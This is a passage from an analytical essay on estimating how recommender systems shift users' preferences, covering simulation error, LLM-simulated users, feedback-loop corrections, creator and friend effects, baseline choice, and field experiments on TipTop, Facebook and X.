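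A model can also miss causes that lie outside the part of the platform it covers. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 180 purchases and similar events on Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform. They used a language model to trace what led to each one and checked the results by hand. More than 60 percent of the decisions depended on something from over three days earlier, and 82 percent of the paths to these decisions crossed between parts of the platform, such as search, videos and live streams. These are plausible explanations, not measured causal effects, but they suggest that a model trained on one evening's video choices would often attribute a change in interest to the wrong cause.

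### Changes that last

The equation in the numerical example assumes that influence is reversible, so the user's interest falls again once the political feed stops. But if she learned from the feed that her council plans to close her children's school, she may keep following local politics whatever the feed shows her.

We can represent this with a second model in which interest rises according to the same equation but never falls. In this example, the user's interest starts at 0.500 and the other values are unchanged (a = 0.05, m = 0.4, b = 0.10).

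| Step | Deployed feed, both models | Neutral feed, reversible model | Neutral feed, irreversible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.593 | 0.407 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.660 | 0.340 | 0.500 |
| Long run | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

If everyone's interest rises throughout the logs, the reversible and irreversible models fit equally well, but the long-run induced shift is 0.333 in the reversible model and 0.167 in the irreversible one. Both models have the same value of b, the strength of the feed's pull, so unlike in the previous section, the difference doesn't come from an unknown b. If the platform replaced the deployed feed with the neutral one after the user had settled at 0.667, the reversible model predicts that she would return to 0.333, and the irreversible model predicts that she would stay at 0.667.

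Observing a few users whose feeds suddenly became less political would distinguish these two models. A slow change in m, the level a user's interest would settle at without a feed, is harder to detect. The equation fixes m at 0.4, but it could instead move 1 percent of the way towards her current interest at each step, as a habit might. For the original user, who starts at 0.300, the paths with a fixed and a moving m would differ by at most 0.001 over ten steps on the deployed feed. In the long run, however, a moving m would take her interest all the way to the political share of the feed, which is 0.8 for the deployed feed and 0.3 for the neutral one. The induced shift would then be 0.5 instead of 0.333.

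A model that assumes people return to an earlier taste can fit a short log very well and still mispredict their preferences over a year. The test by Carroll and colleagues provides no evidence about habits that develop slowly, because its trajectories have ten steps and its simulated users form their expectations of the feed from the latest slate of recommendations alone.

### Small errors over many steps

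Now suppose the model is almost right. Given any history, its probability for any event at the next step is off by at most two percentage points. Statisticians call the largest such difference the *total variation distance*. A distance of 0.02 would be excellent for a model of human behaviour.

In the worst case these errors add up over a rollout, so after T steps the probabilities can be off by up to 0.02T. After 50 steps this limit reaches 1, the most that two probabilities can differ, so it no longer guarantees anything. A slightly tighter bound comes from pairing real and simulated users so that, at each step, at least 98 percent of the pairs that still agree continue to agree. After 50 steps, at least 0.98^50, or 36 percent, still agree, which limits the error to 64 percentage points, still too much to be useful. To guarantee an error of at most 10 points after 50 steps, the simple bound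 requires a model that is accurate to within 0.2 points at every step.

The actual error may be much smaller than the worst case, depending on how people's preferences change. If a model overestimates the next value of the user's interest by 0.005 each time, the equation's pulls shrink the accumulated error by 15 percent per step, so it never exceeds about 0.033. If the pulls shrank the error by only 1 percent per step, it would reach 0.20 after 50 steps and eventually approach 0.50. Self-reinforcing preferences can make the error even larger. In the simulation by Rossi and colleagues, one wrongly simulated early click could change the news reader's whole path. An analyst therefore can't assume that errors will fade unless she already knows a good deal about the dynamics she is trying to estimate.

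Tests of next-click accuracy don't measure how the model's errors accumulate, because each prediction starts from what the user actually did. If the model was wrong about Monday, it still receives her real Monday history before it predicts Tuesday. A year-long simulation of a feed she never used has no real history to correct the mistake, so later predictions build on it.

A model can also predict next clicks accurately without representing how the feed changes preferences. A model that assumes a user's interest at the next step will equal her current interest would predict very well on the deployed feed. At the first step of the original example, it would predict an interest of 0.300 instead of 0.355, which raises the average loss by about 1 percent if she picks politics with a probability equal to her interest. By step 20 her interest has almost settled, and the error is close to zero.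 But the model leaves out the feed's effect, so if we start it from 0.667 and switch to a neutral feed, it predicts that her interest will stay at 0.667.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that predicting behaviour well can give some confidence in a model's estimates of preference shifts. That confidence should be limited, because in their own results, networks that did well on the logged policies still placed natural preferences much too close to the content that the engagement policy promoted. A better test would simulate a long path under a policy the model has never seen and compare it with what real people did.

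### Do simulated users behave like real people?

When a simulator uses a language model to play the user, one mistake can also lead to more. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, for instance, the language model periodically updates each user's profile from her whole simulated history, so an unrealistic choice can affect the profile it uses to make later choices.

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce, but several have appeared since. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same AI agent. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its conversations, results and ratings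 matched those of the people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar in style, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach instead of complaining.

The participants in that study were playing a role, however, and someone told to book a flight never decides that she doesn't want one. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

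The simulator overestimated interest by only 0.09 points for customers who eventually paid, but by 0.40 points for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 percent of the sampled messages, and simulated non-buyers in 13.5 percent. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error to a fifth of its original size, but the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers barely changed because the simulator now underestimated buyers' interest.

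This kind of error could seriously distort a natural trajectory. A random feed consists mostly of things a user doesn't care about, so her path depends on how she loses interest. Chen's results come from a single-author preprint about one service, and sales conversations differ from browsing. But the test was also easy, because every simulated message followed a real history, so errors couldn't build up as they would over a rollout.

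The study of 200 Kuaishou users over three months by Chen, Xu and colleagues is closer to recommendation. It tests how well language models predict what each user did next, in 6,000 tasks covering behavior from liking a video to talking to customer service. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a smaller sample, so the task is hard for people too. The real users responded positively to less than 10 percent of what they saw, and the simulators the paper examines overestimated engagement by 40 to 60 percent.

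The simulators also made people too alike. Among real users, one person's behaviour varied over time only 0.29 times as much as behaviour varied between people. For simulated users the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87, which made them much harder to tell apart. Such a simulated population could have a realistic average natural trajectory but far too little variation around it, which would be a serious flaw in a study of polarisation.

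The paper also reports that real users' interests changed more from day to day than synthetic users' did (0.63 versus 0.17, where 1 means that consecutive days have no topics in common). But the synthetic figure comes from a separate set of artificial conversations, not from simulations of the same Kuaishou users, so it doesn't show how fast a simulated Kuaishou user's interests would drift.

These language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Zhou and colleagues found that outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

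The experiment by Meshi and colleagues comes closest to the test that a natural trajectory requires. They randomly assigned shopping tasks to a good recommender or a deliberately bad one that misunderstood requests, and collected 4,146 conversations with 897 people. They then built two simulators using only the conversations with the good recommender. One looked up similar conversations to use as examples, and the other was a language model trained on the conversations. When the simulators were first run with the bad recommender, the simulated shoppers became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as the real shoppers did. Their behavior was closer to that of real people than the behavior produced by a simulator given only written instructions.

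This shows that a simulator can learn something about how people react to a policy that isn't in its data. But a separate classifier still recognised nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial, and the researchers tested only one kind of bad recommender. The shopping sessions were also too short to show how tastes develop over months.

Other researchers check simulators against past product tests. *SimUSER* (2025) compares its simulated users with the results of 55 online experiments and reports a higher correlation than two earlier simulators. The comparison used the average number of pages people visited, which reveals little about their preferences. A person may visit more pages because she enjoys the feed or because she can't find what she wants. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) makes a similar comparison for food recommendations, and acknowledges that simulating a continuous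 media feed may require simulated users whose preferences evolve and persist.

Adding more detail to simulated users can also create new errors. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) finds that, in the simulators it examines, a setting meant to control only how long a user browses also affects what she prefers. If a researcher lowered this setting because people would probably browse less on a random feed, the simulated users' tastes could change too, and the researcher might mistake that change for an effect of the feed.

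### Are there stable preferences to estimate?

All these are errors only if a user has preferences that a model can get wrong, which some psychologists doubt. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2008 article by Dan Ariely and Michael Norton whose title states that actions create preferences and don't just reveal them. A user may click on a political video because the slate contained little else, remember that she watched it, and conclude that she is interested in politics. Her choice is then weak evidence of what she wanted beforehand.

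A model can let each choice change a person's next preference. It is harder to answer the stronger objection that people have no settled preferences at all, and decide on the spot based on the options, the order they appear in and their own mood. Carroll and colleagues concede that by "preferences" they mean a hidden quantity behind behaviour at a given moment, which is poorly suited to describing what people want in the long term.

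One reply is to model only behaviour instead of preferences, comparing how often a user would pick politics from the same test slate after a year on each feed. This comparison is meaningful even if preferences don't exist. It also makes the decisiveness problem less important, because a rise from 73 to 88 percent is a change in behaviour whatever the explanation.

But Carroll and colleagues point out that this approach loses the structure that preferences provide. Without a value for each item, an analyst can't calculate their distance D, which measures how much a user would have valued the things she watched if her tastes had developed naturally. The results also depend on the test slate. Suppose a user's preference gap would be 2 after the deployed feed and 1 after the neutral feed, and her decisiveness stays at 1. From a balanced slate, she would pick politics 88 percent of the time after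 the deployed feed and 73 percent after the neutral feed, a difference of 15 percentage points. From a slate that is 90 percent political, she would pick it 99 and 96 percent of the time, and the feed would seem to have hardly changed her.

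## Does the baseline already contain the deployed system's influence?

The estimated natural trajectory can contain the recommender's influence even when the choice model and user dynamics model are correct and the logs contain many random slates. The deployed system has usually been running for years before the analysis starts, and it has changed the users, and perhaps also the videos on offer and the users' friends. In most cases this pulls the baseline towards the path that users actually took, so the analysis underestimates the recommender's effect.

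### Users who have already changed

In the numerical example, the user's interest rises from 0.300 to 0.594 after ten steps on the feed that is 80 percent political. A forward estimate of her path on a neutral feed starts from 0.594, while a retrospective estimate starts from her first day, at 0.300.

| Step | Deployed feed | Neutral feed from step 10 | Neutral feed from the first day | Shift, forward estimate | Shift, retrospective estimate |
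|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.327 | 0 | 0.268 |
| 11 | 0.605 | 0.555 | 0.328 | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| 15 | 0.635 | 0.449 | 0.330 | 0.185 | 0.304 |
| 20 | 0.652 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 0.268 | 0.320 |
| Long run | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At step 11, the retrospective shift is more than five times the forward one, because the forward estimate leaves out the 0.268 by which the feed had already moved her by step 10. The omitted amount shrinks by 15 percent per step, so the two estimates are fairly close by step 20.

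Like the stepwise baseline, the forward estimate is suitable for judging today's feed but not the recommender's total effect. Carroll and colleagues (2022) developed the retrospective method for this reason. They point out that earlier policies may already have pushed users' preferences to extremes, and a forward prediction would miss that.

The two estimates agree in the long run only because the equation lets her interest fall again. In the irreversible model from the previous section, where interest can rise but never fall, a neutral feed that began at step 10 would leave her interest at 0.594 permanently. The forward estimate of the long-run shift would then be 0.072, compared with 0.333 for the retrospective estimate. A forward estimate made after her interest had settled at 0.667 would show no shift.

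Inferring the preferences she had on her first day solves this problem if the platform logged her early behaviour. In the test by Carroll and colleagues, every log begins with the user's first slate, and the simulated users start with an accurate idea of what the catalogue contains. Real logs may begin much later, for example because the platform deleted old records or changed how it stores them.

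The analyst then has to run the user dynamics model backwards, which magnifies errors. In the example, each step back divides the error by 0.85. An error of 0.02 in her interest at step 10 becomes an error of 0.10 on her first day. If the logs began at step 20, the same error would grow to 0.52, too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. In this equation, the error shrinks again when the analyst runs the neutral feed forward from the first day, so the estimate for the present would still be good.

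We can't count on that with other kinds of dynamics. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, users move towards items they like, and the more they like an item, the more they move. Let c_t be a user's affinity for an item at step t, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let η be the strength of the effect. If the recommender shows the same item every time, then

1/c_t² − 1 = (1/c_0² − 1) / (1 + η)^{2t}

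Suppose η is 0.1, and two users start with affinities of 0.2 and 0.8. After 50 steps their affinities are 0.9991 and 0.99998. If the logs began at that point, an analyst couldn't tell from clicks which user had been nearly indifferent. The analyst could still infer that both users had liked the item from the beginning, because the sign of the affinity never changes in this model.

### Dynamics learned from the deployed feed

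The recommender's influence can also enter the baseline through the user dynamics model. If that model is trained on logs of a constant feed, the level it predicts users would reach on their own may actually be the level that feed produces.

Retraining can repeat the mistake. Suppose users' interest in politics would settle at 0.400 without a feed, and the ranking always shows 13.3 percentage points more politics than their settled interest. After the first round, their interest settles at 0.489. The platform then retrains its user model with 0.489 as their natural level, and the ranking adds 13.3 points to that. Their interest settles at 0.548 after the second round and 0.588 after the third, and eventually reaches 0.667. In the third round, the estimated shift is 0.040, the difference between 0.588 and the supposedly natural 0.548, although users are 0.188 above the level they would have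 reached without a feed.

The model can also overestimate the system's influence if, as in the earlier example, it lacks information that the ranking used and so counts the ranking's accurate predictions as influence.

A model can lack this information even if the platform recorded it. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, argue that feature engineering, A/B testing and splitting a system into modules often lead developers to ignore features they have observed. This has effectively the same result as never observing them. For example, one team's model might use people's age to shortlist videos, while another team's user dynamics model leaves age out. The user dynamics model would then attribute some of the differences between age groups to the videos.

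The meaning of the data may also change over time. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on product search, warns that repeated interaction between models and users may gradually distort what the learned signals mean. For example, a click on a political video might have been a sign of interest when the platform was new, but a habit five years later. A model that assumes clicks always mean the same thing would misread the clicks from one of those periods.

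The remedies are again independent variation in the slates and complete records of what the old rankings used. Platforms can sometimes recover missing information afterwards. According to Athey and colleagues, they can replay a stochastic algorithm with its logged settings to find what else it might have shown and how likely each alternative was. This helps estimate how exposure affects people, but it doesn't recover what they liked before the exposure began.

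Fresh data have the same limitation. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a campaign gave the recommender new clicks that corrected its errors about users. If our user's interest is 0.594 and the system estimates it at 0.800, fresh clicks will bring the estimate closer to 0.594, but they won't reveal that her interest would have been 0.327 on the neutral feed.

### Do feedback-loop corrections recover past preferences?

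Several methods are designed to undo a recommender's feedback loop and recover users' "true" preferences. Most of them correct the recommender's estimates of what users like without undoing changes in the preferences themselves, so they don't recover a natural trajectory.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* gives the example of two film fans, one who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender first shows both of them a drama. Both rate it highly, so the recommender keeps showing them dramas and infers that they have the same taste. Their tastes never changed, but the recommender's data are too one-sided to show the difference.

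The paper's correction, CAFL, gives each rating more weight the less likely the system was to recommend that item, given its model of the user at the time. If the system had a 50 percent chance of showing someone a drama and a 2 percent chance of showing her a science-fiction film, her rating of the science-fiction film counts 25 times as much as her rating of the drama. The weighted data resemble what the system would have collected by recommending films at random.

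This simple weighting fails if some recommendations were impossible, for instance because the system never recommends the same film to a person twice. CAFL can still work in that case, but it must assume that a user's rating of an item would follow the same distribution whenever she saw it, which rules out the preference changes that a natural trajectory is supposed to describe. It also assumes that recommending an item to one person doesn't affect anyone else's ratings at that step. Even where the simple weighting works, the paper's causal diagram treats true preferences as fixed, so recommendations can't influence them.

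The paper also describes an extension in which preferences vary over time, but reports no experiments with it. If the extension worked perfectly, it would recover users' preferences at each step on the deployed feed. For our user, that would be the correct value of 0.594 at step 10. An analyst would still need a model of how the feed changed her to find the 0.327.

CAFL improves the recommender's estimates in simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier correction. The paper measures the effect of feedback by comparing a recommender that learns from its own recommendations with a "shadow" version that learns from random ones. The shadow version is also a counterfactual, but it shows what the recommender would have learned rather than how users' preferences would have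 changed.

In one of the paper's simulated environments, the feedback loop made users' recommendations less alike than random training data did. So we can't assume that removing a feedback loop will make recommendations more diverse.

Sinha and colleagues start with a table of observed ratings and split it into two parts:

R_obs = R_true + R_recom

where R_recom is the recommender's contribution. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, because any single rating could belong to either part. Their model assumes that the recommender repeatedly fills gaps in the table using similarities between items, that users follow its suggestions with some fixed probability α, and that its effects are too limited to dominate the ratings.

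With these assumptions, there is a formula for R_true. The method breaks the observed ratings, after standardising them, into patterns that many users share, such as a tendency to like the same group of films. Each pattern has a strength, σ_obs. The method keeps the patterns but reduces their strengths to

σ_true = −1/(2ασ_obs) + √(1/(4α²σ_obs²) + 1/α)

If α is 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 shrinks to 0.41, and one of strength 2 shrinks to 0.78. The method therefore attributes a larger share of strong patterns than of weak ones to the recommender. This makes sense if shared patterns are strong because the recommender keeps reinforcing them, but people can also agree for other reasons.

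Sinha and colleagues tested the method on 12 real datasets by estimating the fraction of ratings in each that a recommender seemed to have influenced. Two sets of joke ratings from a site with no recommender scored 0.04 and 0.05. Netflix scored 0.27, and three versions of the MovieLens film ratings scored 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38, with larger versions scoring higher. Sinha and colleagues attribute this increase to recommender effects that accumulated over time. The method can therefore distinguish some datasets collected with a recommender from some collected without one.

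The results for beer and wine are harder to interpret. The three sets of ratings scored between 0.15 and 0.22, higher than the 0.12 for fine foods. Sinha and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that features such as a wine's age or a beer's alcohol content affect many people's ratings in a similar way. If so, the method counted part of a shared taste as the influence of a recommender.

In the model, the "true" ratings also include any influence from advertisements and friends, and the recommender never changes these ratings. If a recommender made someone like political films, her high ratings of those films would be true ratings by this definition. The method tries to recover ratings without the recommender's direct contribution, not the preferences of a person who never used it.

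More recent work mostly has the same goal. *BPL* (2025) builds on two standard corrections, reweighting ratings by how likely they were to be observed and filling in missing ratings. It adds distillation, in which one model learns from another. This should improve predictions of what users like, which could help an analyst estimate u_t but would not provide u_t(π0).

In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) distinguish loops in which a model retrains on its own output from loops in which users change their preferences, and focus on the first kind. Out of 347 papers, they found 24 that tested a correction over repeated retraining or with live users. They also cite simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed in the long term. A correction that works on a single dataset may therefore not even keep a recommender's data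 free of bias, let alone recover what users wanted before they joined.

### Creators follow the ranking

The random feed in the numerical example is 30 percent political because the catalogue is. If creators notice that political videos get more views on the deployed feed and make more of them, the political share of the catalogue may rise to 45 percent. A random feed would then lead the user to 0.433 instead of 0.333. The deployed feed still takes her to 0.667, so the measured shift falls from 0.333 to 0.233, and the recommender appears less influential because it has also influenced the creators.

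Some evidence suggests that creators respond to rankings. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which some creators believed that algorithms favour provocative content and adjusted their work accordingly. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) describes two studies that measured what creators did. In one, creators whose videos received extra exposure made significantly more videos, without a loss of quality. In the other, a field experiment, recommending popular videos increased viewing but could reduce creators' output.

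The second study shows why we can't be sure of the direction of the bias. Suppose a ranking gives a few political creators almost all the views of political content, and the other political creators quit. The political share of the catalogue might fall to 20 percent. A random feed would then take the user to 0.267, and the measured shift would rise to 0.400.

Platforms may have a reason to deliberately influence what creators make. In the economic model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), an algorithm can show people content that isn't good enough to be worth their attention, because their views encourage creators to make better content for other viewers. The catalogue in such a model depends partly on the platform's strategy, so a random draw from it does too.

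One remedy is to draw random slates from an old snapshot of the catalogue, or to give each topic the share it had before the ranking began. With a 30 percent share, the baseline returns to 0.333. But videos in an old snapshot go out of date, especially political ones, and restoring the old shares does not restore the old content. Today's political videos may be shorter or angrier than those of ten years ago because such videos rank better.

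*CHASE* (2026) simulates this kind of change. Language models play creators who repeatedly rewrite documents to raise their ranking by another language model. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that helped a document rank well became less closely related to its quality, as scored by a third model. The ranking model stayed the same, so the change came from the creators' adaptation. The simulation concerns AI-generated search rather than video feeds, and real creators have other goals besides ranking. Still, it suggests that an analyst should examine the content of the videos as well as the number on each topic.

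An old snapshot also differs from what a neutral platform would contain today. If everyone had used a random feed all along, creators would have adapted to that instead. Each video would have the same chance of appearing, so creators could get more views by uploading more videos. A baseline for a whole platform therefore requires a model of how creators respond to the neutral policy. The simulation by Carroll and colleagues avoids the issue by using a fixed catalogue.

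### Friends on the deployed feed

A user who switches to a neutral feed still talks to people who use the deployed one. They send her political videos and bring up politics at dinner. The news outlets she reads may also choose stories that do well on the platform. Her interest in politics then rises because of the deployed recommender, even though her own feed is neutral.

In the numerical example, friends are part of m, the level her interest would settle at without a feed. So far m has been fixed at 0.4. Suppose instead that m rises by half a point for every point that her friends' interest rises above 0.333, and that her friends respond to their feeds and friends in the same way. The long-run results are:

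| Her feed | Her friends' feeds | m | Her interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | Deployed | 0.600 | 0.733 |
| Neutral | Deployed | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.400 | 0.333 |

The shift is 0.333 if only her feed changes and 0.400 if everyone's does. An estimate that treats users one at a time misses the extra 0.067 because it counts her friends' influence as part of her natural development. In a community where people argue against their friends' views, the error could go in the opposite direction.

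This problem also affects the corrections from the previous subsections. Sinha and colleagues include friends' influence in a user's "true" ratings without considering where the friends got their tastes. CAFL assumes only that one person's recommendations don't affect other people's ratings within a single time step, but it cannot represent a friend who changes someone's taste over several months.

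To account for friends' influence, an analyst can simulate the whole network and give everyone the neutral feed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* notes that a large literature models how people change each other's opinions, and that researchers can extend these models to recommendations. The analyst would have to know who influences whom and how strongly. This is hard to learn from logs, because friends often have similar tastes before they meet and then see similar feeds.

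### Who chooses the baseline?

A platform's operator usually has the best data for estimating a natural trajectory. It also benefits if the measured shift is small, since a large one could bring bad publicity or regulation.

The operator could report a small shift without falsifying anything. As shown earlier, changing the baseline from random slates to a popularity ranking reduces the long-run shift from 0.333 to 0.067. If the operator also starts from users' present state and reports the difference after one step, the shift is 0.010. Each of these choices is defensible for some purpose. Critics of the platform have the opposite incentive and could choose unchanged initial preferences as the baseline.

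The operator also decides which data to keep. A retrospective estimate requires early logs, and a fixed catalogue requires a snapshot. If the operator deletes both, perhaps for good reasons such as privacy or cost, outsiders may have only the forward estimate. The method of Athey and colleagues also relies on records of what the system could have shown, which the operator may choose not to keep.

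Industry is heavily involved in related research on feedback loops. Of the 24 studies that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed, 17 had at least one author from industry, and 13 had mostly industry authors. Industry studies and live tests were the most likely to measure performance, such as click-through rates, rather than fairness. The review is about correcting biased data, and companies have an ordinary commercial reason to measure clicks, so these findings are not evidence that anyone chose a baseline to make a system look good. But researchers who want to test a method on a real platform often need the cooperation of the company they are evaluating.

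Fixing the baseline in a written plan before anyone sees the results would remove much of the operator's freedom to choose a convenient one. The plan would have to specify the neutral policy, start date, catalogue and time horizon. An outside group could write it and check the calculations if it had access to the logs. Reporting several baselines also helps, as long as the operator doesn't choose them all.

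### Can any baseline be free of influence?

A platform that most people use probably has no users whose preferences are free of its influence. A new user may come closest, because the analyst can record her preferences before her first slate. But she has probably already been exposed to similar recommenders on other platforms, and her friends may have used this one for years.

To combine the effects on friends and creators in the example, suppose everyone else uses the deployed feed and the catalogue has become 45 percent political in response. A new user who receives random slates from her first day would end up at 0.500. On the deployed feed she would end up at 0.733, so a perfect retrospective estimate of the shift for her alone would be 0.233. If everyone had used a neutral feed and the catalogue had stayed 30 percent political, she would have ended up at 0.333, and the shift would be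 0.400. Both numbers are correct, but the smaller one measures only the effect of her own feed in a world that the recommender has already changed.

The smaller number is much easier to estimate. Users on the same platform can have different feeds at the same time, so the data can contain the relevant comparison. The larger number requires a comparison with a world where nobody used the deployed recommender, and no users in the logs live in that world. Data from before the platform existed can't replace this comparison, because politics, technology and the economy have changed since then. An estimate of the larger number therefore depends on models of creators and friendships as well as the model of the user.

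Sinha and colleagues call their table of true ratings "a convenient fiction" that represents an idealised, unperturbed version of the data. The same description fits a natural trajectory for a whole society. Calculating one can still be useful, provided the analyst states which parts of the world she assumes the recommender never influenced.

New platforms have a better chance of getting a baseline free of their own influence. They can save users' first sessions and a snapshot of the early catalogue, and keep a small group of users on random slates from the start. The baseline would still reflect the influence of older platforms, since users and creators would bring habits from them.

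## What do experiments with real users add?

A platform that randomly assigns some users to a neutral feed can observe how their preferences develop instead of simulating it. The average preference in this group, called the *neutral arm* of the experiment, estimates E[u_t(π0)], and the difference between this average and the average among users who keep the deployed feed estimates the induced shift. This requires no user dynamics model, because the two groups start out alike on average and experience the same outside events.

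The experiment shows the natural trajectory only from the day of assignment. This is the whole path for new users, but for people who have used the deployed feed for years it is only the path after a switch, as in the previous section's forward estimate. In the numerical example, the measured shift would be the same for both groups, because preferences under the deployed and neutral feeds differ by 0.185 after five steps whether users started at 0.300 or 0.667. Real people may respond differently to gaining a recommender than to losing one, so the result may depend on whether participants are new or long-time users.

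Researchers also can't observe preferences directly, and when two groups see different recommendations, their clicks don't show whether their tastes differ. To compare tastes, researchers have to show both groups the same items from time to time, or ask people what they prefer. Many field experiments instead record what people watch and share, or ask about political attitudes, which are related to content preferences but distinct from them.

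### An almost random feed

In February 2023, an Indian platform similar to TikTok stopped personalising the feeds of about 2 million people, 1 percent of its users, and kept another 6 million on the normal feed for comparison. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) calls the platform TipTop and analyses the experiment's first month, using data on 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

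TipTop normally ranks posts using a list of weights that represents each user's tastes. For the treated users, it replaced this list every day with random numbers close to the average list, so the new feed was not a simple random draw from the catalogue. Kalra describes the result both as random posts from the whole catalogue and as a random draw from an average user's feed. These baselines can be quite different, since an average user's feed reflects what people like as well as what creators upload.

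The study focuses on toxic posts, those that an automatic classifier rates as abusive. Treated users saw 27 percent fewer of them in a month, about 14 instead of 19. Those whose feeds had been the most toxic saw 49 percent fewer, while those whose feeds had been the least toxic saw more, 13 instead of 10. But treated users shared only 20 percent fewer toxic posts, because they became 18 percent more likely to share one when they saw it.

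This increase could have happened without users coming to like toxic posts more. Suppose a user shares one post out of every ten she sees, and values toxic posts at 1 and others at 0. Under the logit model, if five of the ten posts are toxic, she has a 15 percent chance of sharing each toxic post. If only two are toxic, the chance rises to 20 percent, because each competes with fewer other toxic posts. Kalra's own model assumes that tastes are fixed.

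In that model, the toxic proportion of what a user shares is q^θ · p^(1−θ), where p is her own taste for toxic posts, q is the toxic proportion of her feed, and θ is how much the feed influences her. Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so halving q would reduce the toxic proportion of her shares by only about 10 percent. However, θ represents how much users adjust to what they think others find acceptable, not how fast their tastes change, so it can't replace b in a user dynamics model.

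Kalra could not have estimated θ from the comparison group alone, because the normal feed matches people's tastes so closely that what they see and what they share always move together. This is a real case of the problem in the section on logs, where b could not be identified because the feed mirrored the user's interest. Even with the experiment, the estimate depends on the assumption that people would otherwise have kept their sharing habits. Kalra tests this on the comparison group, where perfectly stable habits would give a coefficient of 1. She finds 0.82 and reports that she can't reject 1, although 0.82 is almost two standard errors below 1.

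The treatment continued until the end of 2023, and Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 users. After the experiment, the political attitudes of treated users did not differ from those of the comparison group, and the survey was precise enough to rule out differences as large as 5 percentage points. Eleven months is long enough for some slow changes to appear. But the average user had spent only about seven hours a month on TipTop, treated users cut this by 35 percent in the first month, and politics was the platform's least popular genre. A recommender could have much more influence on people who get most of their news from it.

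All participants had used the personalised feed before the experiment. If it had permanently changed their attitudes, removing it would not have reversed the change, and the survey would still have shown no difference.

### Switching a recommender on and off

A large trial on Facebook and Instagram had the same limitation. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. This changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that the algorithm may still have influenced people before the trial, with effects that lasted after it was switched off.

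They tested this on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This let them measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and off for people who had been using the algorithmic one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

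| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. For example, people who were switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

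Three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed, so a lack of data doesn't explain the asymmetry. If switching the algorithm off reversed its influence, the estimate for all attitudes would be about −0.124. The estimate is 0.017, and its p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

The equation in the numerical example predicts equal and opposite effects, so it doesn't fit this result. The irreversible model, in which interest can rise but never fall, fits better. But the accounts people follow could also explain the result, even if tastes are reversible. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed keeps showing posts from those accounts after the algorithm is gone.

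Gauthier and colleagues checked this with a browser extension that recorded some participants' feeds. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had never switched. The sample was small, but this is direct evidence that a deployed recommender can influence a supposedly neutral baseline.

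In the numerical example, suppose a user's chronological feed would normally be 50 percent political, which would bring her interest in politics to 0.467. The deployed feed, which is 80 percent political, raises it to 0.667, a shift of 0.200. Meanwhile, she follows more political accounts, so her chronological feed becomes 70 percent political. If she switches back to the chronological feed, her interest falls only to 0.600. An experiment that switched the recommender off would therefore measure a long-run effect of 0.067, a third of the original shift, even though her tastes are completely reversible.

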